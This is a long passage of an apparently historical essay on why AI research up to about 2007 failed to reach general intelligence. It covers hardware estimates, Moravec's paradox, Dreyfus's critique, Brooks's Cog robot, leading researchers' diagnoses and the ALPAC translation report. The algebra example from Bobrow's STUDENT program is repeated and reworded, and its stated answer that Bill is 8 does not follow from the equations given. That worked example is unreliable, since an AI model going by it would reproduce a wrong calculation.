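Cheaper special-purpose machines often performed worse than expected. In 1992 Moravec tried to run a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine, which had 4,096 small processors. Because the processors were slow to exchange data, he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, twice the 20 MIPS he got from the computer on his desk.

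More computing power made chess programs much better. Companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Over forty years, the number of move sequences that programs could explore grew ten-million-fold, and their play improved from hopeless to world-champion level. Programs that read print or recognised speech also improved quickly once affordable computers passed 10 and then 100 MIPS.

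Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to depend on computing power, and had chosen subjects where progress seemed to be limited by knowledge instead. Progress in chess therefore does not show that faster computers would have helped with common sense.

Hanson also asked why, if computing power set the pace, the field shouldn't fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a simple model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations get enough power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with the same total budget get it in year 14. But the ten would have to make all the discoveries themselves, and he doubted that they could do enough trial and error in that time. So even the leading advocate of the hardware explanation accepted that more power would not be enough without people to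 find the program.

Others on his side of the argument agreed. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil called sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and McClelland listed four other kinds of progress he thought AI needed.

### McCarthy's case for old computers

In his 2007 guide, McCarthy still held that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". A typical AI computer of 1977 ran at about 1 MIPS, so he was suggesting that a program could manage with about a hundred-millionth of the computing power Moravec estimated.

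Estimates based on the brain give an amount of computation that should be enough for a mind, but as Carlsmith stresses, they do not give the minimum. Brains can be very wasteful. Moravec estimated that a person doing general calculation performs at less than a millionth of a MIPS, though he put the brain's capacity at 100 million MIPS. McCarthy thought brains might be similarly wasteful at many other tasks. When people outperformed computers at a task, or computers needed a huge amount of calculation to match them, he took this as a sign that programmers did not understand how to do the task efficiently.

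Robot vision partly supports Moravec's view. In the 1990s several programs could find an object in a jumbled bin, but they took about an hour on a 10-MIPS computer. Moravec estimated that a robot would need 10,000 MIPS to do this at a useful speed, so the method worked but the computers were a thousand times too slow. However, no known method for understanding a children's story needed only a faster computer to work.

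Moravec conceded on Edge that existing computers might be able to run a very abstract program with humanlike intelligence, but said that devising one might be "superhumanly difficult". Replying to another commentator on his 1998 paper, he asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about 1,000 times smaller than a person's, whereas he considered the computers AI researchers had used 100 million times too weak. The comparison makes McCarthy's position look optimistic, but brain size alone is a poor guide to intelligence, since an elephant's brain is larger than a human's.

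Memory would not necessarily have stopped McCarthy's program. A medium-sized computer of 1980 had about a million bytes, far too few for the 100 million facts that Lenat thought a typical person knows, but a slow program could have kept most of them on disk or tape. The program would still have needed to acquire those facts. Cyc's builders never managed to enter that many by hand, and a program that used as much computation to learn as Moravec thought the brain does would need 500 million years at 1 MIPS to get through early childhood. McCarthy's claim therefore requires either a practical way to write down what a child knows or a way to learn it with vastly less computation than that, and nobody had found either by 2007.

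## Arguments from human skill and attempts to build a robot child

Some critics thought nobody could ever write down what a child knows, because most of it is skill rather than facts. In their view, AI had started with the reasoning of educated adults when it should have started with what infants and animals do.

### The wrong end

According to Brey (2001), early AI's highest goal was a computer with an adult's intelligence and reasoning ability. Humphrys (1997), in *AI is possible .. but AI won't happen*, argued that a logical field would have started with an "artificial biology", then studied how animals see, move and handle things, and only afterwards turned to language and abstract thought. He blamed vanity for the field's actual order, because people can impress their friends by playing chess well but not by walking, which their friends can also do.

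This history is a little unfair, because researchers had also worked on abilities that infants have, such as perception. Rosenblatt's perceptron was a model of perception, and Moravec was already working on computer vision in the early 1970s. Progress in this area was very slow.

In 1988 Moravec described the contrast in a form that became known as Moravec's paradox. Computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving, and has made people so good at both that they don't notice the difficulty. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it, so a machine doesn't have to be very good to match them. Humphrys similarly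 argued that evolution took 3 billion years to produce apes, but only about 2 million more to produce language.

If Moravec's theory is right, older skills should generally be harder to engineer, so an easy ancient skill or a hard recent one would count against it. Handwriting is an awkward case because people have been writing for only about 5,000 years, yet LeCun's team had to train a network to read it. Moravec could reply that reading uses the ancient machinery of vision, but the same reply could explain almost any hard recent skill, which makes the theory difficult to test. Later events did not follow the predicted order very well either, since programs learned to recognise objects in photographs several years before they could write a decent page of prose.

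The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has suggested that the paradox mostly reflects what AI researchers find worth working on. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both, so the examples that come to mind are tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

Minsky explained the contrast more simply, by saying that people are least aware of what their minds do best. A programmer can write down the rules of checkers because she learned them as rules, but she cannot say how she recognises a cup. Minsky's explanation fits handwriting better than the evolutionary one does. Limited hardware could also explain the paradox. By Moravec's own estimate, the retina alone does the work of a 1,000-MIPS computer, so a 1-MIPS machine could do algebra but could not see like a child. Because all these explanations fit the paradox, it is poor evidence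 for any one explanation of AI's failure.

### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

The regress of relevance was one part of a more radical argument that Hubert Dreyfus had been making since the 1960s, when he taught philosophy at MIT. He drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people mostly deal with the world by acting in it, without first forming a picture of it. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, gives a late version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

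1. **Skilled people do not follow rules.** Someone leaving a room doesn't identify an object as a door and look up what doors are for. She just goes out. Paying attention to a skill while using it usually makes the performance worse.
2. **More facts do not add up to this skill.** Minsky thought that a few million facts about objects and their functions would give a program common sense. But the fact that a hammer is for hammering leaves out nails, the point of building things and the ability to swing a hammer.
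3. **A program with millions of facts must know which ones matter now.** Minsky proposed "frames", descriptions of typical situations such as a birthday party, that list the facts normally relevant there. Choosing the right frame brings back the regress.
4. **Nobody can fix the relevant facts in advance.** Someone betting on a horse normally considers its age, its past performance, the jockey and the competition. Occasionally it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. An experienced bettor sees the importance of such a fact on meeting it.
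5. **Experience changes what people notice.** A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners of a classroom but attends to the chalk marks on the board. When the room gets too warm, the windows seem to invite opening. She has no list of irrelevant facts to search, because they never came up.
6. **What people notice depends on their bodies and concerns.** A window matters to someone who can feel hot and can reach the latch. A machine would therefore need a body much like a human one, or a detailed model of it, complete with needs, pleasures, pains and a culture.

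The first five steps leave room for programs that learn, and Dreyfus put some hope in a computer model of a rabbit's sense of smell by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. When Freeman's rabbits learned a new smell, the patterns of brain activity for all the other smells shifted too. In his model, each sniff sends the activity towards one of several stable patterns, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, and learning reshapes the bowls. The model keeps no separate record of "carrot". An ordinary neural network is similar, because learning one thing changes weights that the network uses for everything else. The five steps are therefore a reason to prefer learning to hand-written knowledge.

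The sixth step has much less support. A program could learn *which* things matter to people without having a body, even though things may matter to people only because they have bodies. People's needs show in much of what they write, and language models later learned a great deal from this evidence. Dreyfus could not have known this in 2007, when no program without a body had anything like a child's sense of what was relevant. He thought there was no chance of ever building a computer with detailed models of human bodies and brains.

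### Robots without a central model

Rodney Brooks reached some of the same conclusions by building robots. Earlier robots usually built a model of their surroundings, planned a route through the model and then moved. If somebody shifted a chair in the meantime, the model was wrong. In 1986 Brooks published the subsumption architecture, a design with no central model.

A simple version has two layers. The lower one, "avoid", turns the robot away from anything its sensors detect nearby. The upper one, "explore", picks a direction and drives the robot that way. The explore layer contains nothing about obstacles because the avoid layer deals with them. When the layers conflict, a fixed order of priority decides which one controls the robot. The robot needs no rule about chairs staying where they are, because if a chair moves, the next sensor reading changes.

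Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, reported that a series of such robots ran without supervision in ordinary offices. In a passage quoted in *Intelligence without Representation*, a later history that borrowed his title, he said that his robots could contain partial models of the world and that he rejected only traditional models and explicit representations of goals.

For insect-like walking, at least, a better method mattered more than a faster computer. *Building Brains for Bodies* (Brooks and Stein, 1993) describes a six-legged robot with 19 motors and about 60 sensors. Its control program ran more than 1,500 tiny processes on a single chip. Most ran 10 to 25 times a second and used at most a few dozen instructions each time, so the whole program needed only about 1 MIPS, as much computing power as researchers had in the 1970s, though seven smaller processors handled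 the sensors and motors.

Brooks wrote in *Peer Review*, a later essay on his blog, that the approach also led directly to the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that has sold more than 30 million units. A descendant of the architecture controls characters in most video games.

Dreyfus called the work an important advance but compared the robots to ants. They responded to a small, fixed set of features chosen by their designers, and they did not learn. They never had to work out what was relevant, so they avoided the frame problem without solving it. A more basic limit is that a robot can use the world as its own model only for things within range of its sensors, whereas a child can act on her memory of biscuits in a closed cupboard.

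### Turing's child machine

In 1950, before the field had a name, Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He wanted a faster method than programming an adult mind by hand. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need at most a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need about fifty years. That estimate of 3,000 person-years looks shrewd beside the 2,000 that went into Cyc.

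Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. This resembles evolution, but he expected it to be quicker because the experimenter could choose the changes intelligently. He taught one such machine a few things, but thought his teaching methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He died in 1954 without taking the work much further.

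Turing did not think the machine needed a body. In an earlier paper he had considered a robot that would roam the countryside and find things out for itself. He called this probably the sure way to a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical. In 1950 he suggested trying both abstract activities such as chess and a machine with the best sense organs that money could buy.

### Cog

Brooks's group at MIT began the second experiment in 1993. According to Discover's *The Robot That Loves People*, he returned from a sabbatical with one big project left to do, a humanoid robot called Cog that would learn intelligence by having human experiences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett joined the team, and his paper *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot* listed speech, handling objects by sight and various kinds of self-protection among Cog's planned abilities.

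Dennett thought it might be much easier to build an infant robot and let it grow up than to design a finished adult. McIntosh objected in *Re*, an online comment on the paper, that the designer would still have to plan for the adult and would also have to design how the robot grows up. The objection is fair, because an infant robot saves work only if a fairly simple way of learning can produce complicated abilities, and nobody in 1993 knew of one that could produce a child's abilities.

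Brooks and Stein justified Cog's human shape with a theory that people understand abstract ideas through bodily ones, as when they "confront" a problem. Cog would therefore have a spine that could sense imbalance and strain, and it would discover "up", "near" and "far" by moving. It would first learn to treat similar situations alike, until an observer could say that it had put the red blocks together. Later, language would let it describe its own behaviour in such terms, and it would begin to use symbols.

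Their chart for 1993 to 1997 started with eye movements and went on to hand tracking, grasping, recognising faces and taking turns in conversation. It ended with a simple early language, symbols and imagination. The team would build in several reflexes that control human eye movements, rather than have the robot learn everything. They called the plan provisional and said the main benefits would come from trying to build the robot, not from the finished robot.

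They also thought that computers were, for the first time, plausibly powerful enough. Their first computer could have up to 256 processors running at 16 megahertz. Even if every processor completed an instruction on each clock cycle, that would be about 4,100 MIPS, or 1/24,000 of Moravec's figure for the brain. They planned to replace it with a faster one, but its limited power makes their optimism look premature. They were also short of money, so the first body was a torso with no arms or hearing and only black-and-white vision.

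By 1999 the robot Cog had 21 movable joints and senses of sight, hearing, touch, balance and limb position, according to *The cog project* (1999). In *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (1998), Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues said the aim was a system that could do many things in the real world, as a person can, rather than master one subject.

### Learning by poking things

From 1999 to 2004 DARPA paid for a programme of developmental robotics, in which robots acquire skills in stages, much as children do. The researchers used Cog and Kismet, a robot with an expressive face. The aim was for soldiers eventually to teach robots by demonstration, for instance by showing them how to open the fuel tank of a captured vehicle. The final report, *Natural Tasking of Robots Based on Human Interaction Cues* (Brooks 2005), lists results year by year.

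Some of the robot Cog's abilities were recognisably infant-like. Cog learned which moving thing in its view was its own arm by waving the arm and checking which movements in the image matched the signals from its joints. It could then find objects that looked much like their background by sweeping its arm across the table. If a patch of the image suddenly moved on contact, Cog treated the patch as an object and the edge of the movement as its outline. After tapping various objects, it learned to predict which way they would roll. People could teach it names for the objects it had found, and by 2004 it could learn sequences of actions with tools and toys.

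Kismet could tell from a speaker's tone whether she was praising, forbidding, soothing or trying to get its attention. It took turns babbling with visitors, who adjusted to its pauses without instruction. Another program distinguished the movement of living things from that of non-living things with more than 85% accuracy on recorded examples. The group wrote the report for its funder and included few other numbers, so it is hard to judge how reliable most of these abilities were.

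Dreyfus's claim that Cog "failed to achieve any of its goals" is too harsh. The group got Cog to do versions of many early items on the 1993 chart, such as tracking its own hand, reaching, and following faces, although this took years longer than planned. Dreyfus was right about the rest. Cog did not learn to hold a conversation, and nothing in the report suggests that its separate skills were growing into a child's general ability. The project was also meant to test Dennett's theory of consciousness, but it had not fully done so by the time of *the attentional spotlight* (2006), a former graduate student's account.

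By 2007 Cog was in a museum. Dennett told Dreyfus that the project had lacked graduate students and that progress on all the goals had been real but slower than expected. Dreyfus replied that students would not have left a project that was making progress. But students also leave when they graduate, and the final report lists seven who had finished doctorates and moved on. DARPA's programme had ended, and the group had already turned to newer robots.

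The design of those robots suggests another reason, which is that no robot in the laboratory had run long enough to gain as much experience as a child. The builders of Domo, a new humanoid, worked to prevent failed gears, overheated motors and broken cables. In 2004, an immediate goal for a robot head called Mertz was still to run for days without supervision. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has about 22,000 hours of experience by the age of five.

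Humphrys had noticed something similar when he saw Cog alone in a dark laboratory on a Sunday afternoon. Young animals grow up among parents and other young, and he doubted that isolated robots could get beyond a certain stage without a society of their own. Cog was therefore a weak test of whether a robot can grow up, though it is better evidence that robot bodies of the time were too unreliable to test this.

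In a 1997 article, Brooks wondered whether all artificial systems lacked some principle that living systems have, and wrote that "perhaps at this point we simply do not get it". Others continued with the developmental approach. Giorgio Metta, who had worked on Cog, moved to Genoa and helped develop iCub, a child-sized humanoid that a European project was still building in 2007.

### Lenat's objection

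Lenat thought that embodiment was a distraction and that starting from a blank slate was unlikely to succeed. His knowledge hypothesis implied that a machine with no knowledge would learn more slowly than any other, so it would make more sense to type in the first million facts than to wait for a robot to learn basic ones, such as that cups fall, by itself.

The objection to blank slates applies more to Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a new notebook than to Cog, whose builders gave it reflexes and a system for directing its attention. If evolution gives babies some of their knowledge in a form that nobody can write down, the people who typed in knowledge for Lenat could not have supplied it either.

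The case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, gives some support to Lenat's position on embodiment. She was about 60, had been blind from birth and had cerebral palsy, and had never used her hands for anything. She could not read Braille and knew books only from recordings and from people reading to her, yet Sacks found her highly intelligent and well read. Evidently, a person can have common sense without ever seeing or handling objects. But Madeleine still had a body that could feel hunger and discomfort, a brain shaped by evolution, and a lifetime of conversation, so her case is weak evidence about a program with none of these.

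By 2007, Brooks had been building robots for two decades without producing a childlike intelligence, so a body and good reflexes were clearly not enough. The Bell Laboratories network had learned to read digits without ever moving a pen, so a machine can learn to perceive some things without acting on them. But Cyc had not shown that Lenat's alternative worked.

Whether a program could acquire a child's common sense without a body remained open. To find out, researchers would have needed to compare two equally good learners with equally rich experience, only one of which could act on the world. Cyc received facts from typists and Cog received images from cameras, but they also differed in how they learned, what they cost and how much they were built to know. Even if one had succeeded, it would have been hard to tell whether having or lacking a body was the reason.

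## What leading researchers said had gone wrong

In the years around 2007, several people who had led AI for decades spoke publicly about its failures. AI Magazine organised a 2008 issue around learning from what went wrong, and in the first article, Doug Lenat asked what had happened to AI. These researchers knew the programs better than outsiders did, but most also had their own projects to recommend, so their reasons matter more than their conclusions.

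### Common sense and single methods

Marvin Minsky had advised Stanley Kubrick on the look of HAL, the talking computer in the film *2001*. In a talk at the Game Developers Conference in 2001, Minsky asked where HAL was. Techdirt's *Where's HAL?* (2001) recommended the talk, particularly for its criticism of genetic algorithms, which improve programs by random variation and selection. Minsky was still giving versions of the talk in 2008.

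Minsky thought the field had made two mistakes. It had started with tasks that educated adults find hard, and it had later split into groups that each pursued a single method. In Edge's *Expertise vs. Common Sense*, he described a program from the mid-1960s, by his student Daniel Bobrow, that solved algebra problems written in English. One of them went roughly like this:

- Bill's father's uncle is twice as old as Bill's father.
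- In two years, Bill's father will be three times as old as Bill.
- Their three ages add up to 92.

Daniel Bobrow's 1964 program STUDENT could solve algebra problems written in English. In one problem, Bill's father's uncle is twice as old as Bill's father, Bill's father will be three times as old as Bill in two years, and the three ages add up to 92. If Bill's age is *B* and his father's is *F*, then *F* + 2 = 3(*B* + 2) and *B* + *F* + 2*F* = 92, so Bill is 8. Most high school students find this difficult. But the program could not handle sentences with other kinds of meaning, and attempts to extend it failed because it contained too little knowledge of how people use everyday language.

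Minsky wrote in *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?* (2008) that progress had been rapid until about 1980, when most researchers each settled on one approach. He listed a fault for every approach. Rule-based systems did not scale up, and formal logic was too rigid to use analogies. Statistical methods did not produce good abstractions. Neural networks could not reflect on their own thinking, and neither "baby machines" nor insect-like robots had ever developed higher thought.

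Minsky's remedy was a machine with many ways to think. It would represent the sentence "Charles gave Joan the book" as a movement of the book from his hand to hers, a change of ownership, and an event that Joan will remember. A program that represents only the movement can work out where the book is, but not whether Joan may sell it. When Minsky's machine got stuck, a part called a "critic" would recognise the type of difficulty and switch to another method, such as looking for an analogy, splitting the problem up or asking somebody for help.

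He told Discover that five good programmers could probably build this in three to five years. No machine built to the design has shown a child's common sense, so the estimate looks very optimistic.

Minsky also argued that hardly anyone was working on the problem. On Edge he estimated that about a dozen people in the world were, compared with perhaps a hundred thousand writing specialised programs. In *Analogy is the difference between human and computer thinking*, a 2011 Web of Stories recording, he said 20 or 30. These counts depend heavily on who qualifies. Cyc's 2,000 person-years average more than 50 people a year, so Minsky must have left out most of its staff.

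In his December 2006 talk *Computers versus Common Sense*, Lenat also asked where HAL was and gave a similar answer. He said computers made "fine idiot savants" but lacked the millions of pieces of general knowledge that people share, and he offered Cyc as the remedy.

Minsky and John McCarthy both valued Cyc but noticed gaps in its knowledge. Minsky said that it had a couple of million facts, such as that people get wet when it rains, but not the right kind of answers to the many questions a three-year-old has, such as why anybody would want to stay dry in the rain when people choose to get wet in the shower. McCarthy once asked Cyc for help arranging a dinner. Its knowledge included the fact that a dinner needs a table and silverware, but not that everybody can share one table while each diner needs their own silverware.

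All three men described a real gap, but "no common sense" nearly repeats the question, because common sense is a large part of what a small child has and the programs lacked. Minsky's claim that researchers neglected the problem explains more, since it implies that more people working on it would have solved it. Cyc is the best test of that idea, and its results are discouraging.

### Ideas that nobody could schedule

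In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (September 2007), McCarthy said that human-level AI needed new ideas, and that it was impossible to give a date because nobody can know when somebody will have one. He had learned this partly from his own mistake in planning the Dartmouth workshop, when he thought that a group of smart people could make substantial progress in one summer. That turned out to be "very much over optimistic".

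He had since watched the same thing happen repeatedly. Somebody points out that the existing approach has not produced human-level intelligence, concludes that a new one must be better, and gets funding. After a while the new approach doesn't produce it either. His example was connectionism, but he admitted that logic, his own approach, had also raised hopes of quick success.

McCarthy's main complaint about learning programs was that they learned to tell things apart but not to describe them. He illustrated this with a problem from Ernest Davis of New York University. Two people are planning a birthday present for a third, who must not find out what it is, so they should not discuss it in front of her or leave it lying around. Anyone who understands the general idea of secrecy can work out these precautions and many others. McCarthy thought that a learning program might at best calculate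 the probability that a particular thing was secret, and would never learn the general idea.

He wanted researchers to write down the logic of about 20 such areas of everyday life. Once they had ten, somebody might notice that the ten were really only three and combine them. He thought logic was as inevitable for AI as calculus is for physics.

McCarthy's reasoning about dates is sound, since people cannot schedule a discovery they have not made. His diagnosis that AI needed new ideas is hard to test, because almost any later advance could count as one. His more specific expectation, that the ideas would come from formalising common sense in logic, has held up poorly. Language models can plan a surprise party and explain why the guest of honour must not see the cake, without having been given a formal theory of secrecy.

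### From a few examples to many

Roger Schank, who had built language programs with his students at Yale, thought the field had been too easily satisfied. In *Where's the AI?* (Schank, 1991), he pointed out that most AI programs before the 1980s were doctoral projects that worked on a few examples, and that it was almost nobody's job to finish them. By his count, Winograd's SHRDLU worked on 31 sentences. A programmer could imitate that in a day by storing those sentences with their responses. The program was interesting only if its method would also work for thousands of other sentences, and Schank had never believed it would.

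Schank had learned how much work this takes from his own programs. In 1976 his students built SAM, which could summarise and answer questions about only a few newspaper stories on a few subjects. Its successor, FRUMP, extracted only the gist. It covered about fifty subjects and succeeded on about 75% of the stories within them. A government sponsor wanted to use it, so Schank hired people to add more knowledge. After a year it was only slightly more reliable.

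Schank's company then built ATRANS, which read messages about money transfers between banks. Covering this narrow subject took about 30 person-years, much of it spent on details such as the abbreviations of bank names. Schank concluded that the intelligence of a program is "in the size". He wanted researchers to choose real problems, do the dull engineering, and build large stores of experts' experiences that a program could search for a relevant case.

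One of Schank's stories unintentionally supports the hardware explanation. In 1974 a colleague at Yale had a program that recognised the spoken numbers from one to ten, probably by comparing each sound with ten stored examples. Schank dismissed it because recognising every word this way would take hundreds of thousands of examples. By 1991 the method was the same, but computers had improved enough that he admitted a program storing every English word was conceivable.

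In the 1970s and 1980s Schank told reporters that machines would be as smart as people within his lifetime. By 2008 he had given up on that goal, and he wrote on Edge that he had changed his mind and did not expect it to happen in his grandson's lifetime either. His main reason was that people do not know what they know. He argued that experts work faster as they learn more, while expert systems slow down as their builders add rules, so experts cannot be using such rules. He proposed building specialised machines instead, such as one with a record of every shipping accident in history and its cause.

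This was a good argument against interviewing experts for rules, but it does not apply to a program that learns from examples of what people say and do. Schank's earlier emphasis on size has held up better than his later pessimism, although the programs that eventually became large enough grew through training, not hand engineering.

### Looking to the brain

Winograd told Swaine in 2007 that the symbolic paradigm "has turned out to be a dead end". He thought human-like intelligence would require a deep understanding of how real nervous systems work. Swaine found the verdict harsh because many talks at that summer's main AI conference were arguably in the symbolic tradition, though the number of talks doesn't show that the approach was making progress.

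Winograd also said that machine learning was the most productive part of the field. He expected it to produce many "somewhat intelligent" systems that would never converge on human-like intelligence. He seems to have been wrong on this point, since language models came out of machine learning and their builders did not first work out how nervous systems operate.

Jeff Hawkins, who had made his fortune from the Palm handheld computer, complained in *Learn Like A Human* (2007) that the program that could beat the world chess champion could not talk about chess or learn backgammon. He traced the problem to Turing, whose test judged a machine by its behaviour and so drew researchers away from studying the brain. Hawkins proposed to copy the working principles of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. In his theory, the neocortex is a hierarchy of memories that store sequences of patterns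 and use them to predict what comes next. He founded Numenta to build software based on this theory.

Howard remarked in a review of Hawkins's book that researchers tend to bristle when a newcomer announces that everyone else has missed the big idea. Their irritation was not an argument against the theory. A better objection is that researchers did not need a theory of the cortex to use prediction, though Hawkins was right to stress it. The most capable later programs also learned by predicting what comes next, but they did it with backpropagation and very little neuroscience.

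McClelland, writing in 2009, was less confident that any one discovery would be enough. He thought more computing power might help but would not suffice without four other kinds of progress:

1. **Knowing what information the world offers.** If a line disappears behind a tree trunk and another comes out on the far side, are they the same edge? Psychologists had based their theories on intuition, for example that people prefer the least curved connection. When two researchers measured how often such lines really belonged together in photographs, the results did not quite fit any existing theory. People's judgements matched the photographs.
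2. **Better methods of learning and representation.** A program also needs a practical way to use the information. McClelland was interested in methods that, given natural images and sounds, discover features like those in the brain.
3. **A better overall design.** Many researchers wanted to combine symbols with networks. McClelland preferred networks throughout, and hoped for computers that did their work truly in parallel.
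4. **Upbringing, culture and education.** Family and society shape a child's abilities from the first months of life, so a machine might need to benefit from similar influences.

Under the first heading, McClelland described a disagreement about what a learner should aim for. It could look for an explicit structure that best fits its data, or learn to predict as well as possible and leave its internal model implicit. He worried that the first approach constrained a learner too much and the second too little.

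Language models use the second approach, and it has worked far better than he feared. They run on highly parallel chips and get a kind of education from human-written text. His list therefore matches later events better than the other accounts do, but it is so broad that almost any success would have matched it to some extent.

### A parable about adding machines

In November 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Artificial Addition*, a parable about a world in which people can add by instinct but have no idea how they do it. Their calculators look up sums in a table that experts have filled in by hand. The table only covers numbers up to 100, so typing in 200 + 200 produces an error.

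Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "Artificial Addition" compares AI research to an imagined field that tries to build calculators without understanding arithmetic. People in that field disagree about how to improve the machines. One wants to enter more arithmetic facts. Others want a machine that learns about numbers by watching apples, reads about them on the web, or evolves. Another predicts that calculators will match the brain's computing power early one April morning in 2031. Others suggest scanning a brain, or training a neural network to add without anyone understanding how it does so.

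None of them asks what addition is. A table for numbers up to 100 needs about 10,000 entries, and one for numbers up to a million needs about a trillion. But someone who knows how to add column by column and carry needs only the 100 sums of two single digits, and can then add numbers of any length. Yudkowsky's argument about AI is roughly this:

1. A program that stores other people's answers cannot produce new ones.
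2. Its builders cannot fix this, because they lack a basic insight into how the answers come about.
3. The popular proposals are all ways of avoiding the search for that insight.
4. A working design is a small target in a vast space of possible designs, so people who aim without the insight will miss.

He supported this with an example from AI's history. A burglar alarm goes off, so there has probably been a burglary. Then the owner learns of a small earthquake nearby, and a burglary becomes unlikely again. Researchers had invented dozens of awkward logics to capture this kind of reasoning before Judea Pearl showed how to do it with probabilities.

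Suppose that burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one day in 1,000, independently of each other, and that either one always sets off the alarm but nothing else does. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a burglary that day is about 50%. If the owner then learns that there was an earthquake, the alarm is no longer evidence of a burglary. The chance drops back to 0.1%, without a special rule for withdrawing the first conclusion.

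The first step of the argument describes MYCIN and Cyc fairly, though both could combine stored facts into some new conclusions. The fourth step is much weaker. Yudkowsky wrote of any such idea that "Until you know your idea will work, it won't," but in his own story, people gained the ability to add through evolution, a process that has no understanding.

Large trained networks have since had the same problem. OpenAI had no theory of intelligence when it built GPT-3, and did not program in a rule for addition. It trained a neural network on text from the web, using a great deal of computing power, which combines three of the proposals the parable mocks. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right but only about 9% of five-digit ones, so it had learned more than a table of sums but less than the full rule. Later models add much longer numbers correctly.

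Backpropagation and attention are insights into how to train a network. The person in the parable who wants to train one could have had them without knowing what addition is, so they don't count as the insights the parable says were missing. Understanding addition still has advantages, because a cheap calculator adds perfectly, while GPT-3 used an enormous network and still made mistakes.

Yudkowsky said in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had expected the technology to get. In the comments on the original essay, one reader objected that even a random shot is more likely to hit than no shot. Another replied that AI was like William Tell's apple, where a near miss could be very unfortunate. The risk of a near miss is a reason to want understanding before building such a machine, but it does not show that understanding is necessary to build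 one.

### How much the testimony is worth

| Researcher | Recommended remedy | Own work |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky | A machine with many ways to think | A book describing that machine |
| McCarthy | Common sense written in logic | Logic for common sense since 1958 |
| Lenat | Millions of everyday facts | Cyc |
| Schank (1991) | Large stores of experts' cases | Teaching software built on such cases |
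| Hawkins | Copying the principles of the cortex | A company doing so |
| McClelland | Better theory, learning methods, design and upbringing | Connectionist models of the mind |
| Winograd | Understanding real nervous systems | SHRDLU, a symbolic program |

A researcher may both work on a programme and recommend it because it is promising, so the pattern in the table does not show that anybody was insincere. It does make statements against the speaker's own interests stronger evidence. For example, Winograd dismissed the tradition that had made him famous, although he had left it long before and had little to lose by 2007. Schank withdrew a forecast he had made for years.

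The researchers agreed most about what programs could not do. Hawkins's chess program that cannot learn backgammon, Lenat's idiot savants and McClelland's bridge program are all examples of the same narrowness. Hawkins's agreement with Minsky and McCarthy is stronger evidence than their agreement with each other, because he came from outside the field, while they had been graduate students together at Princeton and had started MIT's AI project together.

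The researchers disagreed about the causes. McCarthy considered logic fundamental, while Minsky called applying it to thinking "just the wrong thing to do". Winograd and Hawkins wanted to learn from the brain. Minsky told *Discover* he did not see neuroscience as serious, though in 1994 he had called for a large project to map the brain's wiring. He was harsher about robots like those of Rodney Brooks. Kurzweil Library's *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003) quotes him as calling "these stupid little robots" the worst fad and complaining that students wasted three years soldering them.

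Minsky gave different dates for the wrong turn. In the same 2003 report he said AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s", but his 2008 slides describe rapid progress until about 1980. Patrick Winston, who had directed MIT's AI laboratory for 25 years, also blamed the 1980s, according to Big Think's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Failure?*.

Researchers in 2007 had only small neural networks to learn from, so even the best-informed could only guess what one the size of GPT-3 would do.

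## Funding, incentives and the retreat from general intelligence

Neural networks might have been much larger by 2007 if funders had not largely abandoned them in the 1970s. Minsky complained more broadly about the loss of ten-year projects. If he was right, the general-intelligence projects that did get long-term funding should have done better than the rest.

Garvey (2018) points out in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that much of the familiar history of AI's funding comes from AI researchers. They had reason to blame the people who cut their grants, so official reports and budgets are a useful check on their accounts.

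### Maritime piglets

The first big retreat was from machine translation. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that turned carefully selected Russian sentences into good English, such as "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine." Over the next decade the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation spent $19.8 million on machine translation. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, ALPAC, to advise the three agencies on what to do next.

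ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) shows how four programs translated a Russian article on space biology. One program called guinea pigs "maritime piglets". The Air Force's program turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics", because Russian uses one word for both cell and cage and another for both tissue and fabric. To choose the right meanings, a translator has to know that biologists grow cells. Victor Yngve, who worked on translation at MIT, called this problem a "semantic barrier" and thought adequate translation would have to wait until machines could understand the text.

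The committee also looked at tests of whether the output was useful anyway. People reading raw machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Machine translations corrected by hand cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33. There was also no shortage of translators. About 500 had registered with the employment service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

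ALPAC saw no prospect of useful machine translation, but it wanted research on language to continue. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, proposed spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, more than the roughly $2 million a year that had gone to translation. He wanted the work done on a large scale because experiments with miniature models of language had misled people.

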